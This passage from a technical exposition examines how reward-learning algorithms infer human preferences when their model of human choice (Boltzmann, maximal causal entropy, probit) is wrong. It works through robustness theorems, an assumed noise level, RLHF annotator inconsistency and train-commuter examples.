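With κ = 1.1, this is 0.87 after ten data points and more than 0.9999 after fifty. A 10% disagreement about each observation is enough, because the disagreements multiply. If κ is exactly 1, the estimate can't be shifted this way, but then every model gives the data the same probability, so nobody can learn anything from them. Owhadi and colleagues conclude that learning and robustness conflict.

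This is a better reason to worry about reward inference than the billionfold spike, since models of humans are surely wrong by 10% about many choices. It is still a worst case, in which all the disagreements favour the same conclusion. The researchers also find that Bayesian inference is robust when there are only finitely many possible outcomes. For example, suppose a bag holds 102 coins, all fair except one that always lands heads. If a coin drawn from the bag lands heads ten times in a row, the chance that it is the unfair one is about 91%, and miscounting the bag as 100 coins hardly changes this. A commuter choosing between two trains has only two options, so that case is more like the coins than the numbers measured to thirteen decimal places.

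Sprungk (2019), in *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems*, reached a more reassuring result by measuring the modelling error differently. The log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the observed data for each θ. Shift it in both models so that it is 0 for the best-fitting θ. Sprungk then proves that

total variation between the two posteriors ≤ (1/Z) × average change in log-likelihood.

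The average is over the prior, and Z, often called the evidence, is the average likelihood under the prior. A small enough change in the log-likelihood therefore produces a small change in the conclusion.

Sprungk's bound doesn't contradict brittleness, because it depends only on how much two models disagree about the observed data. They can disagree sharply there even if they agree about nearly everything else that might have happened. In both examples above, the log-likelihood changes by about 20 for nearly every θ, so the models are far apart by this measure. Judging a human model for reward inference therefore requires checking how well it predicts the recorded choices under each candidate reward, because good predictions of behaviour in general aren't enough.

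Sprungk's bound also gets weaker as evidence accumulates. More data usually make Z smaller, and small errors in the log-likelihood can add up: an error of 0.01 per choice could reach 10 after a thousand choices. A growing upper bound shows only that sensitivity might increase. Cvetković and Lie (2025), in *Upper and lower bounds for local Lipschitz stability of Bayesian posteriors*, added lower bounds and found that sensitivity does in general increase as the posterior concentrates. So a reward learner with a slightly wrong model of the human can become more sensitive to that error as it becomes more certain.

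### A stricter definition of robustness

The theorem of Hong and colleagues relies on continuous actions and a fixed dataset. Skalse and Abate's analysis requires neither. Their environments have finitely many states and actions, and their learner is given the person's entire policy, so an unlucky sample can't distort the inferred reward.

As before, g is the real process that turns a reward into a policy and f is the learner's human model. Let d be a distance between rewards, such as the STARC distance. Skalse and Abate call f ε-robust to misspecification with g if four conditions hold for all the reward functions under consideration:

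1. If f(R₁) = g(R₂), then d(R₁, R₂) ≤ ε.
2. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), then d(R₁, R₂) ≤ ε.
3. Every policy that g can produce is one that f can also produce.
4. f and g are not the same.

The first and main condition is that if a person with true reward R₂ produces the policy g(R₂), and the learner infers R₁ from that policy, then R₁ is close to R₂.

The second requires the learner to infer rewards accurately when its model is correct. Without it, a model that assigns the same policy to two very different rewards could pass just because g never produces that policy. On the three-option menu, for example, the rewards (4, 2.2, 0) and (4, 0, 2.2) both lead an optimal person to choose A every time, but they are 0.55 apart. The optimality model therefore can't be ε-robust to anything on that menu for ε below 0.55.

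The third condition ensures that the learner never observes behaviour that is impossible under its model. If f allowed only policies that always take the same action in a given state, no reward could explain a commuter who alternates between trains, and the inferred reward would depend on details of the algorithm. The fourth condition is included only because it would be odd to describe a correct model as robust to misspecification.

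If a single pair of rewards violates the first condition, f fails, even if inference works for almost every other reward.

### Similar policies, different rewards

This definition compares f with one particular g. To study small modelling errors in general, Skalse and Abate choose a distance between policies. They call g a δ-perturbation of f if g differs from f but the two models' policies are at most δ apart for every reward. The model f is ε-robust to δ-perturbation if it is ε-robust to every δ-perturbation g that satisfies the third condition.

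They also call f ε/δ-separating if any two rewards more than ε apart lead to policies more than δ apart. They prove that f is ε-robust to δ-perturbation if and only if it is ε/δ-separating.

Suppose that f is separating and the learner infers the reward R₁ from a person's policy g(R₂), so that f(R₁) = g(R₂). Since g is a δ-perturbation of f, this policy is within δ of f(R₂). Because f is separating, R₁ and R₂ are then at most ε apart.

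Now suppose that f isn't separating. Then some pair of rewards R₁ and R₂ are more than ε apart even though f gives them policies within δ of each other. Consider a person who follows f(R₂) when their reward is R₁, follows f(R₁) when it is R₂, and behaves as f predicts for every other reward. This swap changes no policy by more than δ, but the learner infers R₂ when the true reward is R₁.

The swapped person is as artificial as the spiky one, but an ordinary habit that nobody designed around the data can cause the same error. Suppose a commuter very slightly prefers the connecting train, and the Boltzmann model predicts that they will take it on 50.3% of mornings. The direct train leaves from a nearer platform, and out of habit the commuter takes it one percentage point more often than the model predicts. The connecting train's share drops to 49.3%, and the learner infers a preference for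 the direct train. Observing more mornings would only make the learner more confident in this mistake.

### Why no continuous model is separating

Skalse and Abate next prove that no continuous human model is ε/δ-separating for any ε below 1 and any positive δ, if d is the STARC distance and the policy distance behaves like ordinary straight-line distance. Continuous here means that a small change in the numbers of the reward function makes only a small change in the policy. The Boltzmann and maximal causal entropy models are both continuous, so neither is robust to even the smallest perturbation in this sense. (The optimality model isn't continuous, since a tiny change in reward can switch the best action.)

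The reason is easiest to see with the rewards kR and −kR, where R ranks some policies above others and k is a tiny positive number. This is the kind of pair that made parameter distance misleading. Their STARC distance is 1, but both are close to the zero reward, under which every policy is equally good. A continuous model must therefore give them nearly the same policy.

For the original commuter, the connecting train was better by 1.2 points. Multiplying the reward by 0.01 shrinks this advantage to 0.012, and with β = 1 the model predicts the connecting train on 50.3% of mornings. Reversing the scaled reward changes the prediction to 49.7%. The KL divergence between these two policies is about 0.00007, and a smaller multiplier would reduce it further.

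Skalse and Abate don't find this example very worrying by itself, because it concerns a person who hardly cares about anything in the environment. A natural response is to exclude tiny rewards by treating each reward function as a vector and either setting a minimum length or rescaling every vector to the same length.

That doesn't work, because most of a reward's length can come from numbers that don't affect any decision. Suppose a person repeatedly chooses between two options worth 100.006 and 99.994. This reward is large, with a length of about 141.4, but almost all of that length comes from the 100 points common to both options. Only the difference of 0.012 affects choice, so the Boltzmann shares are again 50.3% and 49.7%. Swapping the two values reverses the ranking without changing the length.

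The general proof works the same way. Skalse and Abate start with a reward R at right angles to every reward that gives all policies the same value. They then add the same potential shaping R_Φ to kR and −kR, which doesn't change how either reward ranks policies. Because R and R_Φ are at right angles, kR + R_Φ and −kR + R_Φ have the same length by Pythagoras's theorem. If k is small enough, the shaping can be scaled to make that length any fixed number c. The negative result therefore applies to any set of rewards that contains every reward of some fixed length.

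### Setting a minimum for the part that matters

Padding gets around a limit on the length of the whole reward, but a limit could instead apply only to the part that affects how policies rank, which is c(R) from the first step of the STARC calculation. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the set of rewards might avoid some of their negative results, but they don't work out this case. The argument below isn't in their paper, but it follows from results they state.

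Suppose the learner knows the correct discount rate and transition probabilities, and that for every reward R under consideration, the length of c(R) is between a positive minimum m and a finite maximum M. Let ε be any positive number.

1. The possible values of c(R) form a closed and bounded set in a space with finitely many dimensions. Mathematicians call such a set compact.
2. The pairs of these rewards with a STARC distance of at least ε also form a compact set, because the distance varies continuously once no c(R) can shrink to zero.
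3. In each of these pairs, the two rewards lead to different Boltzmann policies. The Boltzmann model gives two rewards the same policy only if they differ by potential shaping and S′-redistribution, and then their STARC distance would be 0.
4. The distance between the two policies is therefore positive for every pair, and it varies continuously from pair to pair. A continuous function on a compact set reaches its minimum, so there is a smallest distance and it is greater than zero.

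For any δ below that smallest distance, the Boltzmann model is ε/δ-separating on this set of rewards, and so ε-robust to δ-perturbation. The same reasoning works for maximal causal entropy. So the negative result no longer holds once the policy-relevant part of the reward has both a minimum and a maximum size.

The maximum is needed because very strong preferences can also make different rewards produce nearly identical choices. If options A, B and C are worth 40, 22 and 0, a Boltzmann chooser with β = 1 picks A on all but about 15 choices in a billion. Swapping the values of B and C leaves that figure unchanged but moves the reward by a STARC distance of 0.55. Almost any error in the human model would be larger than the difference between the two policies.

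Inference can be brittle even when the set of possible distributions is compact, as *Brittleness of Bayesian inference and new Selberg formulas* describes. The compactness argument works here because the learner sees the whole policy, the policy changes continuously with the reward, and two rewards with the same policy always have the same ordering.

The argument also doesn't establish how large an error the learner can tolerate. With two trains, this is easy to calculate. If the connecting train is better by at least 1.2 points, its real share would have to fall at least 27 percentage points below the model's prediction before the learner got the preference backwards. If the minimum advantage is 0.012 points, a fall of just over 0.3 percentage points is enough. In a large environment, the tolerance could be too small to be useful. Also, nobody can know in advance that a person's true reward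 lies within the chosen limits.

Robustness for most plausible rewards may be enough. Skalse and Abate point out that if 95% of plausible true rewards lie in a set where the model is ε-robust, and the learner picks a reward from that set whenever one fits the data, then the inferred reward is within ε of the true one with at least 95% probability.

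## Which departures from Boltzmann behaviour are harmless?

The size of a modelling error is a poor guide to the harm it does. A habit that shifts a commuter's choices by one percentage point can reverse the preference the learner infers, yet the learner may still correctly identify the favourite of a commuter who picks at random on half of all mornings. Skalse and Abate worked out exactly which people each standard model can misdescribe without harm.

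### People who act as if they had an equivalent reward

In this analysis, an inferred reward is right if it is equivalent to the true reward and wrong otherwise. Equivalence can mean having the same best policies or, more strictly, the same policy ordering. A learner's model f tolerates a real process g if the learner always infers an equivalent reward from behaviour produced by g, subject to the side conditions in the earlier definition of robustness.

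The key lemma is that a model f that recovers an equivalent reward when it is correct tolerates g exactly when

g(R) = f(t(R)) for every reward R,

where t is a rule that replaces each reward with an equivalent one. In other words, the person behaves as the model would predict for someone whose wants differ from theirs only in ways that don't matter.

The proof starts with a person whose reward is R. By the side conditions, f can reproduce their behaviour, so some reward R′ satisfies f(R′) = g(R), and the learner may infer R′. If f tolerates g, then R′ is equivalent to R, so t can map R to R′. Conversely, if g(R) = f(t(R)), the learner infers t(R) or another reward for which f predicts the same policy, and all of these rewards are equivalent to R.

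We can therefore find the harmless errors by listing the changes to a reward that don't matter and checking which of them alter the model's predictions. Each one that does describes a kind of person who doesn't behave as the model assumes, but whose reward the model still infers correctly in every way that matters. So a model has room for error only if its predictions depend on irrelevant details of the reward. If it predicts different behaviour exactly when two rewards differ in ways that matter, no errors are harmless.

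Skalse and Abate point out that if a person would behave identically under two inequivalent rewards, no learner can be sure of recovering the right one, whatever model of human behaviour it assumes.

### The best action must be the most common

A Boltzmann learner used only to find the best policies succeeds if and only if the person takes every action with positive probability and, in every state, the most probable actions are exactly those with the highest Q∗.

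The Boltzmann formula can reproduce any policy that gives every action some probability. Set Q(s, a) = log π(a | s) / β and choose the reward

R(s, a, s′) = Q(s, a) − γ max Q(s′, a′),

where the maximum is over the actions a′ in the next state. The optimal values for this reward are then exactly Q. The most frequent action in the data therefore becomes the best action under the inferred reward, and the learner is right whenever that action really was the best.

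This condition is easy to meet. With three options, it is enough for the person to choose the best one 34% of the time and the others 33% each. The split among the worse options doesn't matter, as long as each is chosen less often than the best. The condition is stricter about ties. If two trains are equally good, the commuter must take them equally often, or the learner will infer a preference that isn't there. That error does no harm by itself, since a machine that always takes the supposed favourite still takes one of the best trains.

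A more serious problem is that the condition can fail when a person plans ahead differently from the Boltzmann model. Suppose the direct train from the earlier example is worth −2.5 instead of −4, so that it beats the connecting route by 0.3 points, and that two equally good onward trains leave the junction. A Boltzmann commuter with β = 1 takes the direct train on 57% of mornings. A commuter who follows the maximal causal entropy model with α = 1 gives extra value to having two good trains at the junction, and takes the connecting route on 58% of mornings. A learner that assumes the Boltzmann model would wrongly infer that this commuter prefers the connecting route, even though the commuter perfectly fits another of the field's standard models.

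### Only the noise level is free

Ranking all policies correctly is much harder. A Boltzmann learner does so if and only if the person is also Boltzmann-rational, and the person's noise level can be any positive value.

This follows from the lemma and the earlier theorem about policy orderings. Of the changes that preserve the ordering, potential shaping and S′-redistribution leave Boltzmann behaviour unchanged. The remaining one, multiplying the reward by c, has the same effect on behaviour as multiplying β by c. The only harmless error is therefore to assume the wrong β for someone whose behaviour is Boltzmann.

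It is harmless for the noise level to depend on the person's reward function as a whole, so that people who care more about their journeys choose more carefully, as long as it is the same in every state. If a commuter is alert in the morning and tired in the evening, the learner will overestimate how much the morning choices matter compared with the evening ones. It will still identify the best train each time, but it may rank two imperfect timetables in the wrong order.

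The maximal causal entropy model is just as strict, since it recovers the ordering only for people who maximise causal entropy with some weight α. For recovering the best policies alone, Skalse and Abate found no condition as simple as the Boltzmann one. The person must act like an entropy maximiser for some reward that has the same best policies as the true one, and people who follow the Boltzmann model don't always do this. The two models can produce the same set of policies. When they do, if assuming one model fails for people who follow the other, the reverse assumption fails too, so the train example implies failure in both directions.

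The optimality model tolerates no misspecification. Even when it is correct, it can't identify the policy ordering, as the earlier three-option menu showed. If the learner only needs the best policies, a version of the model that lists every best action is sufficient when correct. But its predictions change exactly when the best policies change, so by the lemma this version tolerates no misspecification either.

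Skalse and Abate partly answer whether a better model of people would tolerate more errors than the Boltzmann model does. Suppose a model is continuous and its predictions don't change when the reward R is multiplied by a positive number k. As k shrinks towards zero, kR approaches the zero reward, so by continuity the model must predict the same behaviour for R as for the zero reward. This holds for every R, so the model predicts the same behaviour for everybody. The predictions of a useful continuous model must therefore depend on the scale of some rewards, and such a model can naturally be expected to tolerate errors in whatever parameter plays the role of β.

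They also prove that no continuous model can produce every policy that gives all actions nonzero probability while responding only to changes in the policy ordering. Roughly, the set of orderings has one dimension too few to cover all those policies. So a continuous model that can produce all of them, and that recovers the ordering when the model is correct, always tolerates some error. However, these results don't guarantee that it tolerates anything beyond a change of scale.

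### Common departures

The table applies these conditions to a Boltzmann learner. "Yes" means the learner succeeds for every reward function the person might have, and "No" means it fails for at least one. For a single choice between two options, the columns would agree, because identifying the preferred option also determines the whole ordering.

| How the person departs from the learner's model | Right best policies? | Right policy ordering? |
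|---|---|---|
| Different β, the same in every state | Yes | Yes |
| Different β in different states | Yes | No |
| Boltzmann choices with occasional random slips | Yes | No |
| Best action most of the time, otherwise a random one | Yes | No |
| Normally distributed errors, equally large for every option | Yes | No |
| Much larger errors about one option | No | No |
| Repeating the last choice some of the time | Yes | Yes |
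| Constant pull towards one action | No | No |
| Planning around one's own future mistakes | No | No |
| Idling while thinking | No | No |

Random slips add the same probability to every action, so they can't change which one is most common. But they distort the gaps between the other actions, as in the earlier example of a person with lapses.

The row on normal errors covers the probit model, a standard choice in economics. Both probit and the Boltzmann model, which economists call logit, assume that a person misjudges each option's value by a random amount and picks the one that seems best. The errors follow a normal distribution in probit and a Gumbel distribution in logit. If options A, B and C are again worth 4, 2.2 and 0, and the normal errors have the same variance as logit errors with β = 1, the person chooses A, B and C about 83.4%, 15.8% and 0.7% of the time. A learner that assumes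 logit infers values of 4.74, 3.08 and 0, which puts B 65% of the way up from C to A instead of 55%. The learner correctly ranks A first, but a machine using these values would choose B over a gamble with a 60% chance of A and a 40% chance of C, although the gamble is actually worth 2.4 and B only 2.2.

Errors that are larger for one option than for the others can distort the inferred rewards more. Suppose three options are worth 0.2, 0.1 and 0, and a person misjudges the first two with a standard deviation of 1 and the unfamiliar third with a standard deviation of 10. The third option often looks much better or much worse than it is, and the person picks it about 47% of the time, so the learner concludes that the worst option is the best.

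Habit can be harmless or harmful, depending on how it works. Suppose that with probability h a commuter repeats the last choice they made in the same situation, and otherwise makes a fresh choice, taking the connecting train with Boltzmann probability p. The long-run share x of that train satisfies x = hx + (1 − h)p, so x = p. The theorems don't cover this commuter, whose behaviour depends on the past as well as the present state. But a learner that counts choices still ends up with the right shares, although repetition makes each morning's choice less informative.

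A constant bias towards one train doesn't average out. If it adds 0.5 to the log-odds of the direct train and β = 1, the learner underestimates the connecting train's advantage by 0.5 points. This reverses the inferred preference only when the true advantage is below 0.5 points, so each choice based on the reversed preference loses less than 0.5 points. The table lists this as a failure, but it would do little harm to someone whose preferences are usually much stronger.

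### How far off is the reward?

A yes-or-no verdict treats the small error from probit choices like a complete reversal. Skalse and Abate later generalised the lemma using the STARC distance. For the Boltzmann and maximal causal entropy models, f is ε-robust to misspecification with g exactly when the two differ and

g(R) = f(t(R)), with d(R, t(R)) ≤ ε for every R.

The replacement reward no longer has to be equivalent to the true one, only close to it. The rule t may combine any changes that preserve the policy ordering with one further change of length at most

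‖c(R)‖ × sin(2 arcsin ε),

where c(R) is the part of the reward that affects how policies rank. A STARC distance of ε corresponds to an angle of 2 arcsin ε between two standardised rewards, and the shortest move that turns a vector through an angle θ is sin θ times the vector's length. For ε = 0.05, the permitted change is about 10% of the length of c(R). (This formula comes from Skalse and Abate's longer paper and holds for ε below 0.5. The original has ε/2 in place of ε, which doesn't fit the factor of one half in their definition of the distance.)

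By this measure, the probit error above is 0.06, and the error for the person with 10% lapses is 0.07. But robustness requires the bound to hold for every reward, and lapses do more harm when preferences are stronger. If the options are worth 40, 22 and 0, lapses account for nearly all choices of B and C, so the learner infers that those two are equally bad, and the distance rises to 0.29. For values of 1000, 990 and 0, the distance is just under 0.5, because the learner infers that B, which is almost as good as the best option, is as bad as the worst.

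Lowering the slip rate doesn't remove the problem, because at any rate above zero, strong enough preferences bring the distance arbitrarily close to 0.5. The distance can't exceed 0.5 on this menu as long as the person chooses better options more often than worse ones. A Boltzmann learner is therefore ε-robust to uniform slips here only if ε is at least 0.5, even though it always identifies the favourite correctly.

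Skalse and Abate concede that their general condition is hard to interpret. In practice, checking it means simulating a suspected bias for many possible rewards, fitting the assumed model to each resulting policy, and measuring how far each inferred reward is from the true one.

### What the guarantees assume

These results assume the learner has unlimited data. The best action may only need to be chosen slightly more often than the others, but a learner with limited data may fail to detect the difference. If a commuter chooses between two trains and takes the better one on 50.3% of mornings, the learner must observe about 75,000 mornings to have a 95% chance of seeing the better train chosen more often.

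The guarantees also apply only to the environment in which the person acted, and only if the learner has the right transition probabilities and discount rate. Within that environment, an inferred reward that orders policies correctly still does so if the machine starts somewhere else. Skalse and Abate prove that the yes-or-no results don't depend on how the learner chooses among rewards that fit equally well.

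The most restrictive assumption in practice is that the learner can assign any reward to any step. Most real learners compute reward as a weighted sum of a few features, and for them, the best action being the most common no longer guarantees that they infer the right favourite. Suppose a commuter cares only about saving time. Three trains save 10, 9 and 0 minutes, and the commuter takes them 40%, 22% and 38% of the time, respectively. The commuter takes the best train most often, so an unrestricted Boltzmann learner would correctly identify it as the favourite.

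A learner with a single weight on minutes saved can't reproduce those shares. Maximum likelihood instead sets the weight so that the model's average saving matches the commuter's, which is 5.98 minutes. Choosing at random would save 6.33 minutes on average, so the inferred weight is negative, which implies that the commuter likes slow trains. The lemma doesn't rule this out, because it applies only when the model can reproduce the person's behaviour. Skalse and Abate show that their positive results carry over to a restricted set of rewards only if the model can still reproduce the behaviour with a reward from that set.

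### An older result from econometrics

Restricting the reward can also help. Economists have long fitted logit models without knowing whether people's errors follow the logit formula. *Sufficient Conditions for the Consistency of Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Ruud, 1983) identified circumstances in which the estimates still converge to the true values, except for their overall scale, as the amount of data grows. *Consistent estimation of limited dependent variable models despite misspecification of distribution* (Ruud, 1986) studied the same problem for a wider family of models. *Regression Analysis Under Link Violation* (Li and Duan, 1989) extended the idea to a broad class of fitting methods.

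The case of two options shows how it works. Let x be the list of feature differences between the options, θ the person's true weights and G(θ·x) the probability that they choose the first option. The curve G can have any shape as long as the person chooses the better option more often and treats the two options symmetrically. A learner that wrongly assumes a logistic curve still converges to a positive multiple of θ if

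E[x | θ·x = t] = b t

for some fixed list of numbers b. This is a condition on the covariates, the features of the options on offer. Among all the recorded choices with the same true value difference t, the average difference in each feature must be proportional to t. Normally distributed feature differences centred on zero satisfy it.

For any candidate weights w, the average of w·x among choices with value difference t is (w·b)t. Switching from w to the weights (w·b)θ replaces each w·x with this average. That can't worsen the expected fit, because the logit log-likelihood is concave in w·x and the person's choice depends on x only through t. The best fit is therefore a multiple of θ, and the multiple is positive because the person chooses the better option more often.

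A reward whose weights are a positive multiple of the true ones ranks policies correctly. A learner with only a few weights has to fit many different choices at once, and if the features vary in a balanced way, departures from Boltzmann behaviour multiply all the weights by the same factor. The theorem that a Boltzmann learner recovers the policy ordering only from Boltzmann people applies to an unrestricted learner, which fits every deviation in the choice probabilities with a separate reward.

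Without that balance, the inferred weights are scaled by different factors. Suppose avoiding a change of trains is worth 4 points to a commuter and getting a seat is worth 1. The commuter is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, except that they pick at random 10% of the time. If every recorded choice involves a change or a seat but never both, the learner infers weights of 2.65 and 0.89. These weights make avoiding a change worth about three seats, when it is really worth four. With normally distributed feature differences, the same random choices would leave the ratio at four.

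Demonstrations may well lack this balance. A timetable offers only a few combinations of features, often with trade-offs such as faster routes that need more changes. The person's earlier choices also determine which later choices the learner sees. In a long task, the features that follow an action depend on what the person would do next, and so on the weights the learner is trying to find. If the person favours a particular option out of habit, their choice no longer depends only on the difference in value, so even perfectly balanced features may not be enough.

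## Does it matter if the assumed noise level is wrong?

In theory, if a learner has unlimited data, a single β and no limits on the size of the reward, assuming the wrong β for a Boltzmann-rational person only rescales the inferred reward, which doesn't change how policies rank. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, found that assuming too high a β could make a learner act much worse. This doesn't contradict the theory, because the learner in their experiments had only five pieces of feedback and took the size of the reward as known.

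### Evidence against a prior

If the learner's prior treats all sizes of reward as equally plausible, a wrong β does no harm even with few choices, because it only changes the scale of the inferred reward. With an informative prior, β also determines how much weight each choice carries relative to the prior. Suppose a learner assumes that a commuter prefers either the connecting train or the direct train by one point. It assigns a 90% prior probability to the direct train because most commuters prefer it. Over five mornings the commuter takes the connecting train four times, which multiplies the odds that it is the favourite by exp(3β). The probability that the commuter prefers the connecting train is then 33% with β = 0.5 and 69% with β = 1. If 0.5 is correct, a learner that assumes 1 switches to favouring the connecting train on too little evidence. If the commuter took the connecting train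 on 62 of 100 mornings, as β = 0.5 predicts for someone who prefers it, the learner would be almost certain of that preference with either value.

### Two noise levels in one dataset

More data doesn't help if β differs between parts of the data. Suppose a person values features x and y equally, at one point per unit, but chooses carelessly about x (β = 0.5) and carefully about y (β = 2). A learner that assumes β = 1 throughout infers weights of 0.5 for x and 2 for y. It therefore ranks one unit of y (2 points) above three units of x (1.5 points), although the person values them at 1 and 3 points respectively.

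Skalse and Abate's theorem doesn't cover this person, because it assumes that β is the same in every state and for every source of data. In the example, each weight is wrong only by a scale factor, but that factor differs between weights.

Fitting a separate β for each feature wouldn't solve the problem by itself. Choices about x alone reveal only the product of β and the weight. Here that product is 0.5, which could mean a weight of 1 with β = 0.5 or a weight of 0.5 with β = 1. Telling these apart requires choices that trade x against y, or choices made under a known reward.

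Mixing people with different noise levels distorts the inferred reward less when noise level is unrelated to the features of the options being compared. If careful and careless people all answer the same kinds of question, their pooled choices no longer follow a Boltzmann curve, but they still choose the better option more often and the curve is still symmetric. Ruud's result then applies, and with balanced features the pooling shrinks every weight by the same factor.

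There are good reasons to expect the more harmful case. *The Expertise Problem* (Daniels-Koch and Freedman, 2022) observes that one teacher may know some parts of a task better than other parts. The paper is about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which fits a reward to people's judgements of a machine's outputs, such as a chatbot's answers.

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined 44 cases in which an annotator gave the same exchange scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One annotator gave the same chatbot reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The type of content strongly predicted the type of inconsistency. In a second dataset, annotators' demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in how inconsistent they were.

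*Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) estimates one β per person together with the rewards, which would miss this kind of variation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) criticizes models that give each annotator a single fixed value for the same reason. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) instead makes β a function of the teacher's context and estimates that function together with the reward.

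### Demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops

Ghosal and colleagues studied noise levels that vary with the type of feedback. In a demonstration, the person steers an agent, choosing an action at every step. In a comparison, they choose between two finished routes. In an e-stop, they look at a robot's planned route and choose when to halt the robot. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) had shown how to treat all of these as Boltzmann choices, each from its own set of options. Steering can be much harder than comparing, but earlier work usually assumed the same β for every type of feedback.

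The simulations used a ten-by-ten grid of tiles in four colours, with a goal in one corner. The reward was a list of four numbers, one per colour, scaled so that the list had length 1. The learner spread its belief over 1,000 such lists and received five pieces of feedback. Ghosal and colleagues compared three versions of it:

- The default learner assumed β = 1.
- The fitted learner first estimated β from a calibration phase, in which the simulated person gave five pieces of feedback for each of four known rewards.
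- The oracle knew the true β.

Regret is scaled so that 0 means acting as well as possible and 1 means doing no better than a random policy. When the person was much noisier than β = 1, the default learner had far higher regret than the fitted one, which nearly matched the oracle. When the person was less noisy than β = 1, all three had similar regret. The default learner's estimates of the four numbers were less accurate in that case, but this hardly affected its decisions.

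### Why a high guess does more harm than a low one

Ghosal and colleagues trace the asymmetry to how a learner interprets mistakes. If a person picks an option that is Δ points worse than the best one, that choice has a probability of at most exp(−βΔ) under the true reward. For a one-point mistake, this limit is 0.37 at β = 1 and 0.00005 at β = 10, so a learner that assumes β = 10 will practically rule out the true reward after one such mistake.

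An underestimate can't do this to someone who chooses well. If the person picks the best of n options, the true reward gives that choice a probability of at least 1/n whatever β the learner assumes, so one choice can never count heavily against it. (The paper goes further and states that the true reward is then a maximum likelihood estimate for any β. That isn't right in general, because a reward that makes the chosen option stand out more can fit better. The proof leaves out the denominator of the Boltzmann formula.)

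Fixing the length of the reward weight vector also matters, because the learner then can't compensate for a wrong β by rescaling the weights. Suppose the true weights on two features are 0.6 and 0.8. Half of the person's choices are between five units of the first feature and none, and half are between five units of the second and none. The table shows the best-fitting weights of length 1 with unlimited data.

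| Real β | Assumed β | Inferred weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.60 and 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.68 and 0.73 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.17 and 0.99 |

The learner in the last row overestimates β. It could account for the many mistakes in the data by shrinking both weights, but the weight vector has a fixed length, so it shrinks one weight and enlarges the other. The second weight comes out about six times as large as the first, when the true ratio is 4 to 3. Underestimating β by the same factor only makes the weights a little too equal.

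Ghosal and colleagues advise using a low value of β when there is no good estimate. This advice works better for a single type of feedback than for a mixture. In the earlier example with features x and y, the learner underestimated β for choices about y and gave y twice its proper weight.

### Biased and real people

Ghosal and colleagues also simulated people who made Boltzmann-rational choices with β = 1, but based on distorted values. Fitting β lowered regret for people who cared too little about the future and for people who attended mostly to the most intense moments. It didn't help with people who were too optimistic or pessimistic about what would happen. For someone with both of the first two biases, regret averaged 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with the fitted β and 0.05 when the learner was given the exact biases. For people who cared too little about the future, lowering the default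 to 0.5 brought regret closer to the fitted learner's, and raising it to 5 made regret worse.

Seven people then took part in a user study, each giving five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five rewards. To make demonstrating hard, the researchers ran the game at six steps a second and had the agent keep sliding in its last direction if the player did nothing. For each reward, they fitted β to the same person's feedback on the other four. The fitted β did better than β = 1 for demonstrations (p = 0.02) but made no detectable difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly.

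The study is small, with 35 trials from seven people. The participants were pursuing rewards displayed on the screen, so the researchers knew what each player was trying to do, which made calibration possible. Someone who wants to learn a person's own values usually can't assign that person known values first, and Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that how to estimate β in practice is still an open question.

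### Asking the wrong questions

A learner that chooses its own queries also uses β to do so. It picks the query with the largest expected information gain, meaning the one whose answer is expected to change its probability distribution over rewards most. Ghosal and colleagues found that demonstrations, which let the person select from many possible actions, were the best choice only at high β. At low β, comparisons were more informative, even when the person was equally noisy in both. A noisy demonstrator often picks actions that reveal little about the reward, but a comparison can offer just two options that differ sharply.

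This complicates the common rule of thumb of starting with demonstrations and refining with comparisons. Jeon and colleagues found that order best in their simulations, but their learner treated every answer as error-free.

In one of Ghosal and colleagues' tests, the real β was 0.1 for demonstrations, 10 for comparisons and 1 for e-stops. A learner that assumed 1 for all three performed worse mainly because it requested the wrong type of feedback. In another test, the learner assumed 10 when the real values were 1, 0.5 and 0.1. It still requested mostly demonstrations, which were the most reliable type, but gave them too much weight. In the user study, too, the benefit of fitting β was clearest when the learner chose its own questions (p = 0.0001). In *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023), the learner uses a preset β for each teacher to choose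 which one to query, so errors in those values could lead it to query the wrong teacher.

The person's choice of feedback type can also be informative. Jeon and colleagues simulated someone who could either correct a robot or switch it off, and gave that decision its own β. Treating the choice as sensible when it was random led to high regret. When the person chose with moderate care, errors in the assumed β barely changed the learner's beliefs.

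The true β didn't always give the lowest regret in this experiment. Jeon and colleagues averaged regret over all the rewards the learner still considered possible, weighted by probability. By that measure, an overconfident belief can score better than an accurate but vaguer one.

### Lowering β for answers that look biased

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, give every comparison its own β. A language model acts as a judge. It reads the question, the two answers and the annotator's choice, and estimates the probability D that the choice reflects a cognitive bias. The noise level is then

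β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D))),

where θ is a threshold and k sets how sharply β falls around it. On the larger of their two datasets they used θ = 0.4 and k = 30, so a D of 0.3 gives β = 0.95 and a D of 0.5 gives β = 0.05. In practice this is close to discarding the comparisons that the judge distrusts.

Horter and colleagues used two datasets. BRU has 205 multiple-choice questions about eight biases, such as the gambler's fallacy, and CogBias has about 29,000 test cases covering 29 biases. For each question, they paired an unbiased answer with a biased one, and simulated annotators who preferred the biased answer three times out of four. They trained a reward model on these preferences, then used it to train a language model. The table shows how often the language model gave the unbiased answer to new questions.

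| Training | CogBias | BRU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | about 41% |
| β = 1 for every comparison | 1.8% | 9.9% |
| Separate β for each comparison | 67.6% | 49.2% |

The BRU test set had only 21 questions, and the gain there over the untrained model wasn't statistically significant. Fixed β values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 did no better than 1 on either dataset, as expected if a fixed β only rescales the reward.

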